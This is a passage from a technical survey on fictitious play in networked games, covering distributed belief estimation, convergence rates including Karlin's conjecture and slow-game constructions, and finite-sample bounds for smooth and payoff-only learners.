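Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2013), in *Empirical Centroid Fictitious Play*, use such a graph to estimate the average of all players' records, which they call the centroid. Each player chooses a best response as if every opponent's mixed strategy were the centroid. Players see only their own actions and exchange messages once per round. If $q_j$ is player $j$'s record of its own play and $\hat{q}_i$ is player $i$'s estimate of the centroid, then

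$$\hat{q}_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\big[\hat{q}_j(t) + q_j(t+1) - q_j(t)\big].$$

The sum covers player $i$ and every player who can send information to $i$. Each of these players updates its old estimate with the latest change in its own record, and $i$ takes a weighted average of the results. The weights $w_{ij}$ sum to one over $i$ and also over $j$, so averaging spreads information without changing the total of the estimates.

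Suppose three players can talk only along a row, player 1 always plays H, and the others always play T. The true centroid is then one third H. With weights of 1/3 on each link and the remainder on a player's own estimate, the estimates of H develop like this:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

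Player 3 never hears from player 1 directly but learns about player 1's actions through player 2. The errors shrink by a third each round. If players keep changing their actions, new errors appear, but one action changes a record by at most $1/t$. Swenson and colleagues prove that, on any connected communication graph, the estimates are eventually within a constant times $(\ln t)/t$ of the centroid. Errors this small have a finite total effect on the potential, so the usual argument for potential games still applies.

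The theorem requires a potential that stays the same when any two players swap actions. The centroid then approaches the set of equilibria in which all players use the same strategy, but the players' own frequencies may not approach an equilibrium. Suppose two players in a coordination game start with H and T. The centroid is one half, so both are indifferent and may repeat their actions forever. If they do, the centroid stays at the mixed equilibrium, but the players never coordinate.

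On most payoff graphs, the players are not all interchangeable, so Swenson and colleagues also allow several classes of players, each with its own centroid. Only players within a class need to be interchangeable. On a star with identical outer players, the centre forms one class and the outer players another. On a ring of five or more, no two players have the same neighbours, so each player is its own class and the rule becomes ordinary fictitious play.

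Populations fit this description well because their members are interchangeable. If the populations are of equal size and every edge game has an exact potential, the game among all the individual agents has one too. The theorem for classes then applies on any payoff graph, so if agents use exact best responses and estimate every population's average accurately enough, those averages approach the set of Nash equilibria. Agents can form these estimates by exchanging messages, without seeing any neighbouring population's average.

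### Tracking every player separately

Eksin and Ribeiro (2016), in *Distributed Fictitious Play for Optimal Behavior of Multi-Agent Systems with Incomplete Information*, drop the requirement that players be interchangeable. Each agent estimates every other player's record of play. It observes the actions of the agents it can communicate with, and for everyone else it averages the estimates those agents send. If the communication graph is connected, average play approaches the Nash equilibria of any potential game, and so of any exact potential network. This holds even if the agents are uncertain about the payoffs at first, provided their beliefs about the payoffs converge fast enough.

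The drawback is the amount of information. With ten populations of 1,000 agents, each agent would track nearly 10,000 records instead of ten averages.

Eksin and Ribeiro simulated five robots that each had to choose one of five targets and earned nothing if another robot chose the same one. Every robot's choice could affect every other's payoff, but the robots could communicate only through a central robot. The robots covered all five targets within 100 steps.

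The paper also contains a simpler rule, in which agents average only their contacts' actions and use the result as an estimate for everyone. The proof relies on a lemma that this estimate approaches the true average on any connected graph. The lemma is false on a star, where each outer player's only contact is the centre. If the centre always plays H and four outer players always play T, the outer players estimate that everyone plays H, although its true share is one fifth.

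*Decentralized Fictitious Play in Near-Potential Games with Time-Varying Communication Networks* (Aydın, Arefizadeh and Eksin, 2021) allows links to appear and disappear. The links that keep recurring must together connect all the agents, and each must reappear within some fixed number of rounds. Agents need not coordinate their weights. The estimates again have errors of order $(\ln t)/t$.

This result also covers games at a small distance $\delta$ from a potential game, such as potential networks with a few low-stakes competitive edges. With $N$ agents, the potential eventually stays at or above its lowest value among approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain much more than $N\delta$ by switching. This matches the guarantee for players who observe everything, but it is weaker than convergence to equilibrium. For example, in the earlier two-player stag hunt, the lowest potential at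 an equilibrium is $-1/3$. An even mix of stag and hare is not an equilibrium, but its potential is $-1/4$, so the bound does not rule it out.

None of these theorems covers zero-sum networks, but exact play should converge there too if the estimates become accurate. A best response to a slightly wrong belief is an exact best response to a nearby belief, and the argument that extended the zero-sum theorem to discrete rounds still works if the errors shrink to zero. Dishonest messages are a bigger problem. Swenson and colleagues assume that players do not manipulate their messages, which is reasonable for robots or radios with a common designer, but in matching pennies a player could gain by misreporting past play.

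### Agents who see only payoffs

An agent does not need to observe its neighbours if it learns what each of its actions would have earned. As with smooth regret matching, averaging each action's past payoffs leads to the same choices as smooth fictitious play on any graph, apart from the effect of starting values.

Usually, though, agents learn only what their chosen action earned. Kara and Başar assume that agents also see how many of the others chose each action. Each agent keeps a table of estimated payoffs for every combination of its own action and these counts, and updates the table faster than its beliefs. To fill in the table, all agents sometimes choose at random in the same round. In anonymous zero-sum and potential networks, average play gets as close to equilibrium as desired if these random rounds are rare enough.

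Kara and Başar tested the rule on four players who played rock-paper-scissors with each other and received randomly disturbed payoffs. Counting how many opponents chose each action reduced each player's table from 81 entries to 30. Average play approached equilibrium faster than under a version with separate tallies or under individual Q-learning, which uses no information about others' actions.

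Less is known about players who see nothing but their own payoffs, since the convergence results for individual Q-learning cover only two players. Swenson and colleagues mention one result for games with pairwise payoffs. It concerns a continuous-time rule, derived from feedback control, that is stable around some Nash equilibria where ordinary fictitious play is unstable. (Finite-sample bounds for zero-sum networks, the subject of *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024), belong with the question of speed in the next section.)

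## How fast does learning converge, and does network size matter?

In continuous time, exact fictitious play converges at the same rate in every zero-sum network. The sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy, $L$, equals $C/t$ because $tL$ stays constant. The network affects only $C$, the value of $L$ at time 1. In discrete rounds, convergence can be much slower, even with two players.

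### What the continuous-time rate leaves out

Suppose $n$ separate pairs of players play matching pennies. (Edges with zero payoffs can join the pairs into one connected graph.) If everyone has shown heads up to time 1, one player in each pair is losing 1 and could win 1 by showing tails, so $L$ is $2n$ at time 1 and $2n/t$ after that. Each pair learns exactly as fast as it would alone, but $L$ falls to 0.01 at time 200 with one pair and at time 200,000 with a thousand pairs.

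The average gain per player is a fairer measure. In this example it is $1/t$ for any number of pairs. More generally, if all edge payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a player with $d$ neighbours can earn at most $d$. Since $L$ is the sum of the players' best payoffs, the average gain is at most the average number of neighbours divided by $t$. A ring of a million players therefore has the same bound as a ring of three, $2/t$. On a complete graph the bound is $(n-1)/t$, but the most a player can earn grows in the same proportion.

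The theorem guarantees only that each player's gain is at most $C/t$. It leaves open whether gains that start out spread over a large network can later concentrate on a few players.

### Overshooting and Karlin's conjecture

An action's score is the total it would have earned so far, and $tL$ is the sum of the players' top scores. As in continuous time, this sum stays constant while every player's best action stays the same. It rises only when a player has overshot a switching point, and the size of the payoffs limits each rise. In discrete rounds, $L$ is therefore the accumulated overshoot divided by $t$, apart from the effect of initial weights.

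In matching pennies, each run of the same pair of faces lasts one round longer than the run before, so $t$ rounds contain about $\sqrt{2t}$ switches and $L$ is about $\sqrt{2/t}$. Halving $L$ takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that $L$ shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$ in every two-player zero-sum game.

The proven bound was much weaker. Robinson's proof works by induction on the number of actions. Over a long interval, either every action becomes a best response at some point, which limits how large $L$ can be at the end, or some action never does, and play is the same as in a smaller game. Shapiro showed in 1958 that this argument gives a rate of $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ for players with $m$ and $n$ actions. If both have ten actions, the rate is $t^{-1/18}$, so halving the bound takes $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ times as many rounds.

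The first counterexample to Karlin's conjecture, in *A Counter-example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Pan and Daskalakis, 2014), relied on ties between best responses. Two players each name a number from 1 to $n$, and player 1 wins 1 if the numbers match. Ties are frequent, and if an adversary can break them to delay learning, the convergence rate can be as slow as $t^{-1/n}$. In the construction, player 1 repeats one number while player 2 brings its counts for the other numbers up to a common level. Both then play the slow sequence for the game with $n-1$ numbers.

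In the same game, fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate if players break ties by a fixed order of priority. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono prove this in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019), even when the prize differs from number to number. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues proved the same rate in 2025 for generalised rock-paper-scissors, provided both players start alike and break ties by the same rule. So the conjecture could still have been true without adversarial ties.

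### Slow games without ties

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten actions per player in which $L$ shrinks only like $t^{-1/3}$, even though no ties occur after the first round. The game is symmetric, so both players always choose the same action. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the players use one copy for a while before moving to the next.

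In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, runs of one action are about $2\sqrt{t}$ rounds long by round $t$, so switches become rare. In Wang's game, the payoffs between the copies partly reverse this growth. The $k$th spell in a copy starts with runs of about $12k$ rounds and ends with runs of about $24k$, and the next spell starts with short runs again. After $k$ spells, about $36k^3$ rounds have passed and $tL$ is about $4k^2$, so $L$ is about $1/(9k)$. After a million rounds, $L$ is about 0.004, three times as large as in rock-paper-scissors. The players use the tenth action only in round 1, to create small score differences that prevent later ties.

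No convergence rate of the form $t^{-c}$ with $c > 0$ holds for all games. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct, for every $k \ge 2$, a game in which $L$ shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$, again with no ties after the first round. They developed the games with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and verified the construction in the proof-checking language Lean.

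Their method turns a slow game into a slower one, starting from rock-paper-scissors. There, the $q$th cycle through the three actions takes about $9q$ rounds and raises the top score by 1. After $q$ cycles the top score is of order $q$ and the time of order $q^2$, which gives $t^{-1/2}$. The next game makes the players go back and repeat cycles:

- In stage $q$, they play cycles $q$ to $2q-1$ of rock-paper-scissors. This takes of the order of $q^2$ rounds and raises the top score by $q$.
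- Additional actions then restore the differences between the three original scores to what they were just before cycle $q+1$. This also takes of the order of $q^2$ rounds, but hardly changes the top score.
- Stage $q+1$ starts from there, with short cycles again.

After $q$ stages, the top score is of order $q^2$ and the elapsed time is of order $q^3$, so $L$ is of order $1/q$, or $t^{-1/3}$. Treating each stage as one long cycle and repeating the construction gives $t^{-1/4}$, and so on.

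The players must make these moves by best responding to one fixed payoff matrix. An extra action marks the end of a stage. Its payoffs are those of the action that leads at the start of each cycle, adjusted for the number of cycles left, so it becomes the best response exactly when the last cycle ends. The players choose it once and then play two groups of reset actions. The first group lowers the scores of all the old actions so that the players don't choose them, and the second raises those scores to the levels needed for the next stage.

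The game's symmetry makes it hard to reset the scores, because any payoff that lets a reset action change an old action's score also lets the old action change the reset action's score. At every stage, the same payoffs must therefore restore the old scores and keep the reset actions unused until their turn. Abernethy and colleagues write the scores and run lengths as polynomials in $q$, so that a finite set of equations covers all sufficiently late stages.

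The game for a given $k$ has $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player. With 95 actions ($k = 9$), the rate is $t^{-1/9}$, while the Robinson–Shapiro bound allows a rate as slow as $t^{-1/188}$. The worst possible rate without adversarial ties lies between the two, but exactly where is unknown. It is also unknown which properties of a game guarantee $t^{-1/2}$. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) note in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* that Karlin's conjecture remains unsettled for random games.

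### Bounds for zero-sum networks

Two populations joined by a single edge form a network, so exact play on zero-sum networks can be just as slow. The same rates hold when one population plays one of these symmetric games against itself, if all its agents start with the same beliefs.

The known upper bounds that Abernethy and colleagues review are for two players. Ewerhart and Valkanova's proof for networks in discrete rounds gives no rate, because it only shows that late play stays close to some continuous path. Robinson's theorem does, however, imply an explicit bound for every zero-sum network. Imagine two managers, each of whom has a copy of the whole network and chooses an action for every player in it. Players in one copy play their edge games against their neighbours in the other copy. If the managers choose $x$ and $y$, the first receives

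$$\Phi(x,y) = \sum_i \sum_{j \text{ next to } i} x_i^{\top}A_{ij}\,y_j .$$

In a zero-sum network, $\Phi(x,x) = 0$ for every profile, mixed or pure. Applying this to the even mixture of $x$ and $y$ gives $\Phi(x,y) + \Phi(y,x) = 0$, so the managers play a symmetric zero-sum game. A manager's best response makes every player best respond to their neighbours' average past play. So if both managers start and break ties the same way, each copy reproduces fictitious play on the network.

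This gives another proof of Ewerhart and Valkanova's theorem for discrete rounds. It also shows that $L$ shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(2M-2)}$, where $M$ is the number of combinations of everyone's actions. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, so the bound is $t^{-1/2046}$, which is too slow to be useful in practice. For separate pairs of players, the bound is also far slower than the actual rate, because $M$ grows exponentially with the number of pairs while the actual rate stays the same.

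### Potential networks can be exponentially slow

When neighbours share an interest, the potential $P$ rises at rate $L$ in logarithmic time $s = \ln t$. Since $P$ can rise by at most $R$, the difference between its highest and lowest values, $L$ must have been at most $R/\ln t$ at some moment before time $t$. This bound guarantees that $L$ has been at most $\varepsilon$ at some moment only once $t$ reaches $e^{R/\varepsilon}$.

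Panageas, Patris and colleagues proved in 2023 that an exponential wait can really occur, even when just two players always receive the same payoff. The number of rounds before they get close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of actions. The following game shows how. Each cell gives the payoff of both players:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
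| Row 1 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The only equilibrium is the cell that pays 16. If play starts at 10, the players climb the staircase one step at a time. By the time they reach 12, player 1 has played row 1 for 12 rounds. Column 2 would have earned player 2 a total of 132 in those rounds, and column 3 nothing. At 12, column 3 gains only 1 per round on column 2, so player 2 needs 133 rounds to switch. The players spend 1, 11, 133, 1,729, 24,207 and 363,105 rounds on the successive steps and first reach the equilibrium in round 389,187. If each player has a fifth action and the staircase continues to 18, they need about 105 million rounds.

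They come close to equilibrium much earlier if closeness is measured by how much a player could gain by changing strategy. At the end of the run on 15, neither player could gain more than 0.07. A similar distinction applies to zero-sum games. Markakis and Santorinaios cite a 2010 result of Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein that players may need exponentially many rounds before they first choose an equilibrium action. They point out that this does not contradict Karlin's conjecture, which concerns possible gains.

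### How many rounds smooth players need

Smooth players avoid the slowest cases, but noise keeps them away from exact equilibrium. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, calculate how many rounds two players need to bring their total possible gain below $\varepsilon$. In their full-information setting, each player sees the other's mixed strategy and moves their own strategy partway toward the logit response. This update follows the belief equation for populations that see each other's averages, with strategies in place of beliefs. If $\beta$ is large enough and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the players need on the order of $m^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, where $m$ is the larger number of actions.

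The authors later extended their work to networks in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games*. For full information, the effect of the network's size comes out of a short calculation. Their Lyapunov function adds up the best payoffs that smooth players could achieve, counting entropy:

$$V(\mu) = \sum_i \max_y\Big[u_i(y,\mu) + \frac{1}{\beta}H(y)\Big].$$

In a zero-sum network $V$ is at least $L$, because entropy is never negative. Let $n$ be the number of populations, $d$ the largest number of neighbours and $m$ the largest number of actions, with edge payoffs between −1 and 1. If beliefs move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward current play, then

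$$V_{\text{new}} \le (1-\alpha)V + \frac{\alpha\, n\ln m}{\beta} + 2n d^2\beta\alpha^2 .$$

The middle term appears because $V$ counts the entropy of the responses, which is at most $\ln m$ per population. The last term is the overshoot, which grows with $\beta$ because sharper responses change faster. With the usual tally, $\alpha = 1/(\lambda+t+1)$. Dividing by $n$ and adding up over $t$ rounds shows that the average possible gain per population is at most

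$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+t}\cdot\frac{V(0)}{n} + \frac{2d^2\beta}{\lambda+t}\ln\Big(1+\frac{t}{\lambda}\Big) + \frac{\ln m}{\beta}.$$

Since $V(0)/n$ is at most $d + (\ln m)/\beta$, this bound depends on how many neighbours agents have, but not on the number of populations. For a ring of any length with two actions and $\lambda = 10$, it gives:

| | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
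| $\beta = 10$ | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| $\beta = 100$ | 0.56 | 0.016 |

A high $\beta$ gives a better worst-case bound in the long run but a worse one at first. Actual play may be much closer to equilibrium than these bounds. In matching pennies, for example, the QRE is the Nash equilibrium at every $\beta$, so noise causes no lasting deviation from it.

The logarithm of $t$ comes from weighting all rounds equally. If agents give recent rounds somewhat more weight, with steps of about $2/t$, they need on the order of $d^2(\ln m)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to bring the average gain below $\varepsilon$. For two players, this replaces the factor $m^3$ in Faizal and colleagues' bound with $\ln m$. Bringing the total gain below $\varepsilon$ is harder in a large network, because the average must be below $\varepsilon/n$. The bound on the number of rounds therefore grows with $n^2$.

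### Learning from one's own payoffs

Faizal and colleagues also study two players who see only the payoffs they receive. Each player estimates the payoff of every action and updates the estimate for the action just played. The update is divided by the probability of playing that action, to compensate for rarely played actions being updated less often. Each player's strategy moves toward the logit response to these estimates, but more slowly than the estimates change.

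When $\beta$ is high, the probability of a bad action can become extremely small, which makes the rare updates for that action very large and noisy. Earlier bounds for rules of this kind therefore grew exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. Faizal and colleagues start both players at uniform strategies and track how quickly any probability can fall, which gives a bound of order $m^{10}/\varepsilon^{8+\nu}$, up to a logarithm, for any positive $\nu$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this bound by more than 256, compared with 4 when players see each other's strategies.

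### Faster variants

No-regret rules reach Karlin's rate on every zero-sum network. Whatever rule the players use, $L$ at their average strategies equals the sum of their average regrets, because the payoffs they earn sum to zero. Cai and Daskalakis's convergence result for no-regret learning therefore comes with a rate. One such rule, follow the perturbed leader, adds random amounts to the scores before choosing the best action, and its average regret shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$. In *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, Dziwoki and Horčík likewise find that perturbing the payoffs before each best response reduces the number of rounds fictitious play needs. The expected number is logarithmic in some cases, although the perturbation requires going through every action.

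Markakis and Santorinaios instead change the step size, which is $1/t$ in round $t$ of ordinary fictitious play. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies $L$ by $1-\eta$ if the current best responses stay best throughout the step, so a longer step reduces $L$ more until a player's best response changes. In their *almost greedy fictitious play*, both players use the step size between a small minimum $\delta$ and 1 that makes $L$ smallest.

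Without the minimum step, the method can get stuck. For example, if both players start with rock, the best first step takes them to one third rock and two thirds paper, where paper and scissors are tied. If they choose paper again, no further step in that direction lowers $L$. A tiny forced step breaks the tie, but it limits the final accuracy unless $\delta$ shrinks over time.

In a random game with 50 actions per player, the method reduced $L$ to 0.0001 in just over 4 seconds, while ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds. Experiments with up to 500 actions suggested that $L$ scales roughly as the number of actions divided by the number of rounds.

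Markakis and Santorinaios also state a theorem that $L$ falls like $1/(\kappa T)$ after $T$ rounds, where $\kappa$ depends on the ratio of the payoff gap between the best and second-best actions to $L$. They define $\kappa$ as the largest value of this ratio over all non-equilibrium strategies, but the proof needs a lower bound on the ratio. No positive lower bound holds for all these strategies, even in matching pennies, because one player can be almost indifferent while the other is far from equilibrium. A complete proof would have to bound the ratio at the points the algorithm visits, so for now the evidence for the $1/T$ rate is experimental.

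The method also requires someone who knows all the payoffs to choose a common step, which makes it an algorithm for computing equilibria rather than a model of independent learners. On a large network, one step would have to suit every edge. With many separate pairs of players, some pair is nearly always close to a switch, so the pairs may converge more slowly together than each would on its own.
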